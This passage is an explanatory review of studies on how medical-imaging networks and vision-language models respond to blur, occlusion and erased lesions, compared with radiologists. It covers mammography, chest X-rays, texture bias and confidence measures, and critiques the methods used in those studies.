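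The researchers then blurred the images only inside the boxes, only outside them, or everywhere. They tested networks trained on sharp images on all three versions. They calculated the results separately for each radiologist's boxes, then averaged them.

For soft tissue lesions, blurring outside the boxes lowered class separability about as much as blurring the whole image, while blurring inside them lowered it much less. Makino and colleagues write in the body of the article that the fine detail the networks use "may be scattered across the image", but in the abstract they place it outside the suspicious regions. The wording in the body is safer, because blurring inside the boxes did have some effect.

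For microcalcifications, mild blur inside the boxes lowered separability about as much as mild blur everywhere, so at those levels the networks mainly used the same places as the radiologists. Beyond a certain level, more blur inside the boxes did not lower separability further, presumably because the specks had already disappeared, but more blur outside the boxes did. The networks therefore seem to have used some detail from elsewhere in the breast even for small, localised lesions.

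The comparison is uneven because the boxes cover very little of the image. Three boxes that don't overlap contain 187,500 pixels, about 3% of a GMIC input image, so blurring outside them affects the other 97%. If a network were slightly sensitive to blur everywhere, blurring the outside would have nearly all the effect, even if nothing there were special. It would have been fairer to compare blurring the suspicious boxes with blurring boxes of the same size at random places in the breast.

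Many breasts also had no boxes, and Makino and colleagues don't explain in the article how they treated them. If they kept these breasts in the analysis, blurring "outside the boxes" blurred the whole breast, and blurring "inside the boxes" blurred none of it. This could have affected many cancers, since radiologists caught only 62.1% of cancers in the earlier comparison on sharp images.

Suppose, for example, that a network used fine detail only in the lesion, and that blurring the whole image lowered its hit rate by 20 percentage points. With boxes around 62% of the cancers, blurring inside the boxes would lower the hit rate by about 12 points. Blurring outside them would lower it by about 8, because that would blur the unboxed cancers. This would wrongly suggest that the network used detail outside lesions, but it would not produce the reported pattern, in which blurring the outside did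 nearly all the harm. Healthy breasts might account for some of the remaining difference, because separability also depends on false alarms and most healthy breasts would have no boxes.

GMIC cuts out patches of 256 by 256 pixels, almost the size of a box. If it cut out the patch around the lesion, blurring inside the box would have blurred nearly all of that patch. That blurring did little harm, so either the fine detail in the patch mattered little or GMIC took its most important patches from somewhere else. Researchers could check by comparing the places GMIC chose with the places the radiologists marked.

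### Three possible explanations

The tissue around a cancer may contain a real sign of disease. Radiologists do slightly better than chance when they judge the healthy breast of a woman who has cancer in the other one, so some information does seem to exist outside the lesion. A network trained on very many exams might have learned to use it better than people do. If so, it should detect the same sign in exams from other hospitals, and perhaps in mammograms taken before a cancer became visible.

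The networks may instead have learned a shortcut left by the scanner or by image processing. Makino and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that partly relied on how common the disease was at different hospitals. Something similar could happen in mammography if one clinic saw more women with cancer and its machine left a distinctive grain in the image. A network could then raise its scores whenever it detected that grain. Because the grain would be fine, cover the whole image and be ignored by radiologists, this shortcut would produce much the same results as a real sign of disease. But the shortcut would fail at a hospital where the grain had no link with cancer.

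The third possibility is that the networks' processing is fragile. Blurring nearly the whole image could disrupt a network's later layers and change its score, even if the blur removed no evidence of cancer. The networks recovered after training on blurred images, which fits this explanation well but would also fit the other two if coarse structure carried the same information as the missing detail.

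Some experiments could help tell these explanations apart. The new network in the table would train only on tissue away from any lesion, using biopsy-confirmed lesion locations instead of the radiologists' boxes.

| Experiment | Sign of disease | Shortcut | Fragile processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the new network at the same hospital | Better than chance | Better than chance | Close to chance |
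| Test it at a hospital with other equipment | Better than chance | Close to chance | Close to chance |
| Give the original network images with altered contrast but intact fine detail | Little change | Little change | Clear drop |

Makino and colleagues did not run these tests, and the results might not be clear-cut. A network could use both a real sign and a shortcut, and still be fragile.

### Information that radiologists don't see

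Networks can find information in medical images that experts don't notice and that may have nothing to do with disease. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists tend to believe is almost impossible to tell from an image. The networks' area under the ROC curve was 0.91–0.99 for X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

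The researchers then filtered chest X-rays to find out which frequencies carried this information. Networks trained on low-pass images did well even when the images were badly degraded, and those trained on high-pass images did well even when people could no longer recognise any anatomy. Shrinking the X-rays to 160 by 160 pixels left the area under the curve above 0.95, and results were better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. Blur still hurt performance, with areas of only 0.64 to 0.72 in a separate test on blurred images.

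The information was also spread across the image. When the researchers divided each X-ray into nine parts, removing any one of them made little difference, and in most cases a single part was nearly as good as the whole image. Networks could also predict race from only the lungs or only the rest of the image, though less well than from the complete X-ray.

Gichoya and colleagues checked several obvious explanations. For mammograms, breast density gave an area under the curve of 0.54, or 0.61 when combined with age, well below the network's 0.81. The networks also did well when all the images came from a single type of equipment or a single hospital, which makes it less likely that they were simply recognizing the scanner.

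This makes it more believable that a mammogram could contain useful information, scattered across the breast, that radiologists don't notice. It also shows why such information might be unwelcome. If one group of patients had more cancers in the training data, a network could give that whole group higher scores without finding any lesions. There is no evidence that GMIC or DMV did this. The race signal differs from whatever the mammography networks used, because it was present in coarse structure as well as fine detail.

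Researchers using heart ultrasound videos reached a different conclusion about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well. The researchers suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, by detecting other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large sets of patients. Testing at a second hospital exposed the difference, and the same test would be informative for the fine detail in mammograms.

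### Errors on images with unusual frequencies

Images from different hospitals may contain different amounts of fine detail even if nobody blurs them. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, tested whether these differences are linked to a network's mistakes. They trained networks to recognise three chest conditions in X-rays from a Stanford collection, then tested them on images from that collection and three others.

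For each test image, they calculated the average strength of the waves at each spatial frequency. The resulting curve shows the balance between coarse and fine structure but does not show where anything is. They grouped images with similarly shaped curves and measured the network's performance on each group.

Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size, in some cases nearly twice as much. One of the largest differences was for fluid around the lungs in one outside collection, where the area under the curve was only 0.645 on the worst group. When the researchers divided the same images by the patient's age or sex, or by the direction of the X-ray, every group scored between 0.824 and 0.863.

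The network often made the most errors on images with rare frequency curves, but mainly when the images came from outside Stanford. On Stanford's images, it did about as well on the rare ones as on the others, which suggests that unfamiliarity mattered more than the frequencies themselves. There were exceptions, such as one Spanish collection where the network did better than average on the rare images for two of the three conditions.

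The study can't show that frequency content caused the errors. Very ill patients' X-rays, for example, might look different and also be harder to read, although Halimi and colleagues found no obvious visual or demographic explanation. The worst result among several groups will also be low partly by chance. With 30 images, half of them showing the condition, an area under the curve of 0.645 would have a standard error of about 0.10.

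The X-rays were also only 224 pixels tall. If an X-ray shows 400 mm of the body from top to bottom, the finest pattern it can hold at that size repeats about every 3.6 mm. That is close to the cutoff of the strongest blur in the mammography study, so these results don't apply to the much finer detail that the milder filters removed.

### The texture hypothesis

Makino and colleagues suggest that networks may depend on fine detail because they tend to rely on texture rather than shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made this idea well known. CNNs are convolutional neural networks, the sliding-window type that includes GMIC and DMV.

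The main experiment used pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. A computer program repainted a photograph of, for example, a cat with the texture of an elephant's skin. Ten people and four networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. The instructions told people to choose whatever they saw and did not mention shape or texture.

The researchers then took only the answers that matched the shape or the texture, and counted how many matched the shape.

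| Reader | Answers that followed shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People therefore nearly always called the elephant-skinned cat a cat, while the networks more often called it an elephant. Many of the pictures were hard to recognise, and the percentages leave out answers that matched neither category.

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried simpler pictures. Networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes and worse still on outline drawings, but these pictures look very different from the photographs the networks had trained on. The researchers designed the conflict test to avoid this problem, which also complicates the results for blurred mammograms.

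Networks may favour texture because it is enough to do well in training. One network could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. It had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs in ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for a standard ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues made texture less useful by repainting the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures followed shape in 81% of its answers to the conflict test, up from 22%. They concluded that the preference for texture came from the training data, not the network's design.

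This weakens the link to mammography. Makino and colleagues call the preference an inductive bias, which usually means a tendency that comes from a network's design or training method, but the experiment they cite traces it to a particular collection of photographs. GMIC and DMV did not get it from those photographs, because they were first trained on mammograms.

The network that had learned to follow shape coped better than an ordinary network with almost every kind of damage to photographs, but worse with blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings had added too much fine detail to the training images, and that the network had come to rely on sharp edges. A network can therefore follow shape and still be very sensitive to blur. But training on a mixture of repainted and ordinary photographs improved results on three kinds of blur in a standard test, so the effect depends on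 the training images.

### Fine detail is not the same as texture

Blurring removes fine detail whether it belongs to a texture or a shape. A sharp edge, such as the border of a mass, is a sum of waves of many frequencies, and blurring weakens the high ones, so the edge becomes a gradual change in brightness. The thin spikes around a malignant mass are part of its shape, but they also fade quickly under blur.

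Texture can be coarse. If patches of fat and glandular tissue alternate in a pattern that repeats every 4 mm, a blur with a severity of 1 mm leaves the pattern almost unchanged. In this example, blurring removes much more of the shape than of the texture. A network could therefore fail on the blurred image because it was using the spikes, or succeed because it was using the texture.

Part of the confusion comes from different definitions of texture. Geirhos and colleagues count an area as texture if its statistics stay the same from place to place, whatever the size of the pattern, so even a photograph of many bottles can be a texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) includes fine surface detail and rapid local variation in its definition. If texture means fine detail, blurring removes it by definition, but so would anything else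 that softens an edge.

*Deep Edge Filter* (Lee, Lee and Kwak, 2025) even reverses the terms, treating object boundaries as high-frequency and texture as low-frequency. It describes patterns in a network's internal layers rather than in the image itself, but it shows that using "high frequency" and "texture" as synonyms is risky.

Burgert and colleagues measured how much texture and shape remained in 800 photographs after blurring. They used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which would be a severity of about 1.3 mm on a mammogram with pixels 0.1 mm wide. The blur lowered their texture measure to 35% of its original value, but also their shape measure to 66%. A bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces while avoiding strong edges, was more selective and left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape.

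The marked-region experiment gives some indirect support to the texture explanation. If the boxes contained the whole lesion, most of the harm came from blurring areas without lesion borders or spikes, which makes lesion borders a less likely source of the detail networks use. But healthy breast tissue also has edges, for instance along blood vessels, and the image contains noise, so the detail may not be texture.

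### Removing shape, texture and colour separately

Burgert and colleagues criticise the conflict test for several reasons. The repainted pictures carried over colour and pieces of shape along with the texture, and the texture covered the background as well as the object, so there was much more of it. People also answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which might have encouraged them to think about shape. And when a test forces a choice between two cues, the cue a reader follows may not be the one that reader depends on in an ordinary photograph.

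They therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To remove shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid disrupts the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up smaller parts. They reduced texture with the bilateral filter and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories.

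The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same basic design, but the modern one had a more elaborate training procedure. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer, a network that compares patches from across the image. It learned by matching pictures with text.

| Reader | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
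|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Breaking up small shapes harmed the basic ResNet-50 far more than smoothing the texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, meaning the parts of an object rather than its whole outline. Better training greatly reduced this dependence, which again suggests that a network's design does not determine which cues it uses.

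However, the comparison between cues isn't entirely fair. The bilateral filter left about half of the texture by the researchers' measure, but shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. A stronger filter might have made texture seem more important, so the experiment doesn't settle which cue matters most.

Their title may also mislead readers about the gap between people and networks. When the texture was smoothed, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. A network can depend more on local shape than on texture and still need fine surface detail much more than people do. Makino and colleagues found the same kind of gap with soft tissue lesions, although the people here were naming everyday objects after a brief glimpse.

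Burgert and colleagues then applied the method to networks trained on five sets of medical images. Smoothing the texture lowered accuracy moderately for microscope images of tissue and blood cells, but had little effect for photographs of skin and the retina. Removing colour lowered accuracy substantially in most sets, so the researchers describe medical networks as relying more on colour than networks for ordinary photographs do.

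That description can't apply to mammograms, which have no colour. The only greyscale images tested were chest X-rays, and at 224 by 224 pixels they would have lost most of their fine detail before the experiment began. The results show that different tasks lead networks to use different cues, but not whether doctors would use the same ones, because no doctors took part in the medical tests.

### Which frequencies are enough?

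Blurring tests whether a network still works without some frequencies. Another approach is to keep only a few frequencies and test whether they are enough. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) used this method on networks trained on ImageNet.

Their program divides the frequencies of an image into blocks, keeps a random 60% of the blocks and measures how well the network still recognises a given category. After trying many random selections, it takes the best ones, divides their blocks into smaller blocks and repeats the process. Six rounds leave about 5% of the frequencies, since 0.6 to the sixth power is 0.047. If the network still recognises most pictures in the category from that 5%, the researchers call those frequencies a shortcut.

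Wang and colleagues found such shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers, and most corresponded to textures. The shortcuts helped when the test pictures differed from the training pictures but kept their texture, and hurt when the test pictures were sketches, cartoons or paintings.

These "shortcuts" can be real clues. An elephant's skin is a real property of elephants, even if a network can recognise it from very few frequencies. A mammography network that found cancer from a narrow band of fine detail could likewise be using a real sign of disease. Running this search on GMIC would show which frequencies are enough for it to recognise a malignant soft tissue lesion, but researchers would still need to find out whether the pattern in those frequencies was a sign of disease.

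Networks can also rely on coarse structure when texture would be more useful. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that they consider mainly about texture, such as classifying fabrics and microscope images of bowel tissue. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from the test images and measured the loss in accuracy. Most of the networks' accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies, which they attribute to background features like shading and camera effects.

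Removing the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images raised accuracy by up to 10%. The networks could evidently learn from finer patterns, but had used the coarse ones because they were easier to learn. The same change raised accuracy by up to 40% on images with simulated fog, which mainly alters low frequencies.

Mild Gaussian blur, by contrast, made little difference to the networks trained on complete images. This is the opposite of the result for soft tissue lesions, even though texture was supposed to be the main evidence in these tasks. Blur could harm networks once the researchers had forced them to use finer patterns, because it removed those patterns. A network's response to blur therefore depends on which frequencies it has learned to use, and these can differ from the ones that contain the best evidence.

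To find out whether mammography networks use texture, researchers could smooth the breast tissue with a bilateral filter while keeping the borders and spikes of masses sharp, and then test the effect of softening only the borders. They would have to adjust the two filters to remove similar amounts of fine detail, and train some networks on the filtered images, since networks might otherwise do worse only because such images were unfamiliar. If smoothing the tissue reduced performance more than softening the borders, that would be much stronger evidence that the networks use texture. A bilateral filter also removes noise, so adding new noise of the same strength afterwards would help show whether the networks had been using the tissue or the scanner noise.

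## Does the gap hold for other kinds of image and for the models of 2025 and 2026?

Blur still makes newer models less accurate, but it is unclear whether their accuracy falls more than doctors' does. The largest recent test covered 40 models and seven kinds of medical image but did not measure doctors' accuracy. Two smaller studies gave doctors and models the same altered images, but the researchers covered or erased part of each image instead of blurring it.

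Most of the newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. One such model can answer questions about chest X-rays, skin lesions and microscope slides. The wording of a question can let a model give a plausible answer without using the image, a problem that GMIC and DMV did not have. For example, "Is there a pleural effusion?" suggests that there may be one. Blur would have no effect on a model that answered this way.

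### Forty models on damaged images

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 24,894 multiple-choice questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, close-up photographs of skin, microscope slides and endoscope images. The researchers degraded the images in 18 ways, each at a mild and a severe level.

Three radiologists set the levels by looking at steadily worse images for each type of damage. They defined mild as the point up to which the signs needed for a diagnosis stayed intact, and severe as the point where diagnosis was difficult but still possible. The radiologists also checked the damaged images alongside their questions, and the researchers discarded about 8.3% of them, for instance because the damage had destroyed the evidence or the wording gave away the answer.

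Average accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points across the mild and severe levels combined. This figure gives six abilities equal weight, although only 148 questions tested choosing a treatment and over 13,000 tested mostly naming a disease. A simple average of the models' overall scores shows a drop of 1.2 points at the mild level and 5.8 at the severe level. Every model lost accuracy at the severe level, by between 3.1 and 8.6 points.

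Liu and colleagues call this pattern a "cliff effect", in which performance holds up until the damage reaches a certain level and then collapses. Two levels of damage are too few to show this, because the severe level may be much further from the mild level than the mild level is from the original. A typical fall of six points is also too small to call a collapse.

The table shows the average drop for each type of damage, with the mild and severe levels combined.

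| Type of damage | Examples | All 40 models | 9 commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Streaks in CT scans, ghost images in MRI | 5.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Motion | Rotated or shifted images | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Noise | Random grain | 3.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Resolution and blur | Low resolution, motion blur | 3.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Intensity | Changes in brightness or contrast | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

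Gaussian blur made up only 7% of the questions in the resolution and blur category. Nearly all the rest used low resolution or motion blur, along with a few slides with simulated air bubbles. Low resolution and motion blur also remove fine detail, so the result is relevant to the mammography study, but it is only weak evidence about Gaussian blur. The order of the categories also depends on how much of each distortion the radiologists accepted. If they accepted less blur than noise before a diagnosis became difficult, the models were tested on milder blur.

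Medical training gave no clear protection. The ten models specialised for medicine lost an average of 2.9 points in the resolution and blur category, the same as the commercial models. The other 21 models lost 3.1.

The radiologists set the severity levels but were not scored on the questions, so none of these drops measures a gap between models and people. Liu and colleagues write that doctors can usually reach the right diagnosis from imperfect images, but did not test this. The severe level was designed to be difficult, so radiologists would probably have lost some accuracy too.

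The researchers also tested models on 2,000 questions with images degraded in real clinical use. The models ranked in almost the same order as on the artificially damaged images, which supports using the artificial test to compare models with one another. The ranking doesn't show how much accuracy models lose in clinical use, though, because the order could be the same even if real damage lowered every model's accuracy twice as much.

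Cheng and colleagues published an earlier, narrower test in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Liu and colleagues, it had 6,600 questions covering three kinds of image and five kinds of damage, and tested only whether models could detect disease.

### Why a small drop can mislead

Blur can only remove accuracy that came from the image. A rough estimate of how much of this accuracy a model lost is

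share lost = (S − B) / (S − T)

where S and B are again accuracy on sharp and blurred images, and T is accuracy with no image. Suppose a model scores 60% on sharp images and 57% on blurred ones. If it scores 20% from the questions alone, the image was adding 40 points and blur removed 7.5% of them. If it scores 50% from the questions alone, the image was adding only 10 points and blur removed 30% of them. The drop is three points in both cases.

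The tables in MedQ-Deg give accuracy only with images, so we cannot work out this share for its 40 models. The radiologists' check removed questions that anyone could answer from the text alone, but a model may do well on the rest by learning which answers are common.

Janus-Pro, a small general-purpose model, had the smallest drop in accuracy at the severe level, 3.1 points, but also the second-lowest accuracy on undamaged images, 45.3%. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, scored 69.7% on undamaged images and lost 8.3 points. It was still much more accurate than Janus-Pro on severely damaged images, at 61.3% compared with 42.2%, so Janus-Pro's smaller drop is not a good reason to choose it over Lingshu-7B.

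### Replacing the X-ray with another patient's

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models use the image at all. It tested eight freely downloadable systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Five of the systems were vision-language models, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a simple classifier that received only the image.

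For questions about whether a finding was present, the researchers kept the wording the same and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. The correct answer stayed the same in one version and was reversed in the other. A model that uses the image properly should rarely change its answer in the first version and often change it in the second.

The table shows how many of each model's originally correct answers changed.

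| Model | Same correct answer | Opposite correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 points |

(The last row's difference is slightly smaller than subtraction would suggest because Lotfinia and colleagues calculated it only on questions that Gemma answered in all versions.)

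LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed, but hardly more often when the correct answer had changed than when it hadn't. The other three models used the image, but they kept about half of their answers when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer.

The difference in the last column is each model's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate on the replacement X-rays, which measures how well its answers separate the classes. It is zero for any model that always gives the same answer to a given question, however accurate that model appears on a particular test.

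How accurate such a model appears depends on the mix of cases. One of the language models that received no image scored 55.3% over all the questions, compared with 47.9% for LLaVA-Med and 46.6% for Mistral. It scored 91.8% on 452 questions about findings that were always present. On another set of 80 X-rays, all with the finding in question, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes, while three radiologists scored 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8%.

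If someone blurred those 80 X-rays, LLaVA-Med would still score 100% and the radiologists would probably miss more findings. The result would misleadingly look like strong evidence that models resist blur better than people. Including X-rays without the finding would reveal the mistake, because LLaVA-Med would get all of them wrong.

A better experiment would repeat the X-ray swaps at several levels of blur. If the difference in the last column shrank as blur increased, the model would be losing its ability to tell X-rays with a finding from those without. Radiologists could read the same blurred X-rays, and their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate at each level would provide a comparison.

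### Covering the same areas for radiologists and models

Lotfinia and colleagues gave radiologists and models the same altered images, but covered parts of the images instead of blurring them. Two radiologists read 200 chest X-rays, half with the relevant finding and half without. On the unaltered images, they got 86.0% and 82.0% right, while the eight models got between 50.0% and 73.0%.

Each of the 100 X-rays with a finding came with a box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. The researchers placed a black rectangle either over the box or over an area of the same size in a corner of the image. They told the radiologists to judge from the rest of the image when the rectangle hid the part they needed.

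The table shows how many originally correct answers changed. The third column uses only the 50 boxes that radiologist A considered accurate.

| Reader | Finding covered | Finding covered, accurate boxes only | Corner covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 38.4% | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| Radiologist B | 13.3% | 24.4% | 0% |
| Three vision-language models that used the image | 20.5–27.7% | 18.9–35.9% | 4.8–5.5% |

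With all the boxes included, the models fell between the two radiologists. With only the accurate boxes, radiologist A's answers changed far more often than any model's, but radiologist B's did not. Two radiologists are too few to tell which is more typical, so this experiment does not show that people and models respond differently when the evidence disappears.

Some of these differences may come from how readily each reader says yes. Based on the published scores, radiologist A wrongly said yes to 14% of the X-rays without the finding, and radiologist B to 26%. The systems that used the image wrongly said yes to 40% to 49%. A reader who tends to say yes will often still say yes when a rectangle hides the finding, and will score as if the rest of the image had been enough to detect it.

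A good reader should keep the correct answer when blur leaves enough evidence in the image, but a reader who keeps it when a rectangle hides all the evidence has guessed or relied on something else. Many findings extend beyond the rectangle or have other visible effects, so the radiologists could sometimes still answer correctly from the evidence that remained.

The main runs in this study involved a kind of blur that the researchers did not test, because the X-rays were only 224 pixels tall. The radiologists seem to have read them at the same size. Images that small lack most of the fine detail in a normal chest X-ray, as in the study by Halimi and colleagues, so the radiologists apparently outperformed the models without it. Since they did not read full-size versions, we can't tell how much the missing detail hurt their performance.

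### Answers that outlast the image

With enough blur, an image has nothing left for a model to interpret. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) started with the sharp image of each case and increased the blur over 13 levels, ending with a completely black image. They did the same with random noise. At every level, the model could choose "I don't know" instead of a diagnosis.

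Hao and Floresca used only cases that a model had answered correctly and with little uncertainty when the image was sharp. They tried three models, but only MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had enough of these cases to analyse. The images were photographs of the retina graded for damage from diabetes, photographs of skin lesions, and radiology images with yes-or-no questions.

The breaking point for each kind of image was the first step at which the share of confident, correct answers fell to what a model could score by always giving the most common answer. The table shows MedGemma's answers at the breaking point for blur and with the black image.

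| Images | Cases | Gave an answer at the breaking point | Gave a wrong answer at the breaking point | With a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 256 | 16.0% | 8.6% | "I don't know" for all |
| Skin | 346 | 100% | 65.0% | The same diagnosis for all |
| Radiology | 128 | 86.7% | 19.5% | "No" for 81, "Yes" for 32, "I don't know" for 15 |

The same model therefore mostly declined to answer about blurred retinas but always gave a diagnosis for blurred skin. Hao and Floresca call any answer at the breaking point a "mirage", whether it is right or wrong. They acknowledge that this measure can't show that the model made the answer up, though the word suggests it did. About two-thirds of all the answers about radiology images at the breaking point were still correct, and some of those may have come from evidence that survived the blur.

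The black images show more clearly that a correct answer can have nothing to do with the image. In 32 of the 128 radiology cases, MedGemma stayed correct at every step from the sharp image to the black one. The right answer was "No" in 28 of them, and "No" was also MedGemma's usual answer to a black image. For skin lesions, MedGemma diagnosed every black image as actinic keratosis, the first diagnosis listed. This was correct in 64 of the 346 cases, so its accuracy could appear to recover on a graph when the image became completely black.

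MedGemma's caution with retinal images was also less reliable than it seemed. The model always chose "I don't know" for a black retina image when that option was last on the list, but never when Hao and Floresca moved it to the beginning or middle. The order mattered even for sharp images. MedGemma answered no to 65.8% of 120 radiology questions with the options in their original order, and yes to 77.5% of them with the order reversed.

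Studies that compare models with radiologists on blurred images would therefore need to vary the order of the options. Otherwise, a change in a model's answers might mostly reflect a tendency to choose one position on the list when the image is unclear. Radiologists may have default answers too, but this study had no human readers.

These results apply only to cases that MedGemma got right before the images were blurred, which ranged from a third of the skin images to 59% of the radiology images. Accuracy on these cases could only stay the same or fall. Blur might have corrected a few of the answers that were wrong on sharp images, so the drop in accuracy across all images would probably be smaller.

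### Confidence on damaged images

A drop in accuracy would matter less if models also gave low confidence scores on bad images, because a hospital could then send those cases to a radiologist. In the mammography study, however, "predictive confidence" meant how strongly a model's output leaned towards malignancy, not how certain the model appeared to be of its answer. The fall in GMIC's predictive confidence under blur therefore does not show that it became less certain.

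Liu and colleagues measured confidence by asking each model the same question ten times and checking how consistent its answers were:

confidence = 1 − H / log K

K is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the ten answers, which measures how widely they are spread over the options. With four options, ten identical answers give a confidence of 1, nine identical answers and one different one give 0.77, and an even split between two options gives 0.5.

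Every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy at every level of damage, and the gap grew as the damage became worse. The researchers call this the "AI Dunning–Kruger effect", after the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

The size of the difference is hard to interpret, because this kind of confidence is not a probability of being right. A model that guessed at random among four options would have a confidence of about 0 and an accuracy of 25%. Subtracting accuracy from confidence would make it look underconfident, even though its evenly scattered answers would correctly indicate that it was guessing. The change from undamaged to damaged images is more informative, because it shows that the accuracy of the models' answers fell more than their consistency did.

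A model can also be consistent because it always defaults to the same answer. LLaVA-Med, which says yes to everything, would score as fully confident by this measure, with or without an image.

The other studies measured confidence by the probabilities that models assigned to their answers, and found a similar problem. In the X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the systems' average confidence in their wrong answers ranged from 80.7% to 98.0%. Confidence was also not a useful guide to whether a correct answer depended on the visible finding. Gemma's confidence averaged 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the finding was covered and 99.7% for those that stayed the same.

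Hao and Floresca found that, at the breaking point, MedGemma's uncertainty was usually higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. But when images of skin lesions were blurred beyond that point, 78.5% of its wrong answers still had low uncertainty. A hospital that relied on the model's uncertainty would catch some of its mistakes and miss many others. A separate program that checks image quality before the model answers might be safer.

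Another approach is to train a model to represent uncertainty directly. *MedProbCLIP* (Elallaf, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that matches chest X-rays with written reports. Most such systems turn each image into a single point in an abstract space and look for the nearest report. MedProbCLIP turns each image into a cloud of possible points, which should be wider when the image could match several reports. Elallaf and colleagues report that it was more robust to image damage than three other systems, in tests that included Gaussian blur. They compared it only with other models, and matching is easier to measure than diagnosis because each image already has a known report.

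### The newest models and erased lesions

The commercial models in MedQ-Deg included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. The companies have since replaced them with stronger models, which may respond differently to blur. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In his main experiment, Gurram erased lesions completely.

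The images came from colonoscopy, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and scans of the brain and other parts of the body. A program removed the lesion and filled the space with artificial tissue that matched the surroundings. As a control, it made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. The models could zoom in and adjust the contrast before they answered a question such as "Is there a polyp?"

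The nine models found 82.9% to 88.8% of the real lesions. After the program erased the lesions, the models still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of them. Even the newest models seem to often base their answers on the question rather than the image.

However, two trainee physicians who looked at 32 of the erased images, without knowing which images had been edited, also reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings (35 of 64), in the middle of the range for the models. The program may have left traces of disease, or the images may have contained other abnormalities. The question may also have influenced the physicians, as it seems to influence models. Whatever the reason, the overall result does not show that models report lesions that people can see are gone.

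The colonoscopy images provide better evidence, because the physicians' readings generally supported the claim that the program had removed the polyps. The nine models still reported 45% of them. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that current models may fail where doctors would not, but the readings come from only two trainees and the set of images is small. Gurram says that a study with fully qualified radiologists and endoscopists is under way.

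He also has an interest in the result, because the paper presents his own model, MedScope-4B, as an improvement. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and 1% of the erased polyps. He had trained it on similarly edited images, although he used different editing tools for part of the testing. Its tendency to report less also made it miss real disease, including all 48 cases of collapsed lung in a new set of chest X-rays. After Gurram retrained it with more examples of the condition, it found 53 out of 100 cases in new patients.

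Erasing a lesion tests whether a model changes its answer when the right answer changes, while moderately blurring it tests whether the model can still find the same answer from the coarse structure that is left. A model that reports a lesion whenever the question mentions one will fail the erasure test but pass the blur test. Any blur test of GPT-6 Astra or its rivals would therefore have to include plenty of images without lesions and count false alarms as carefully as missed disease.
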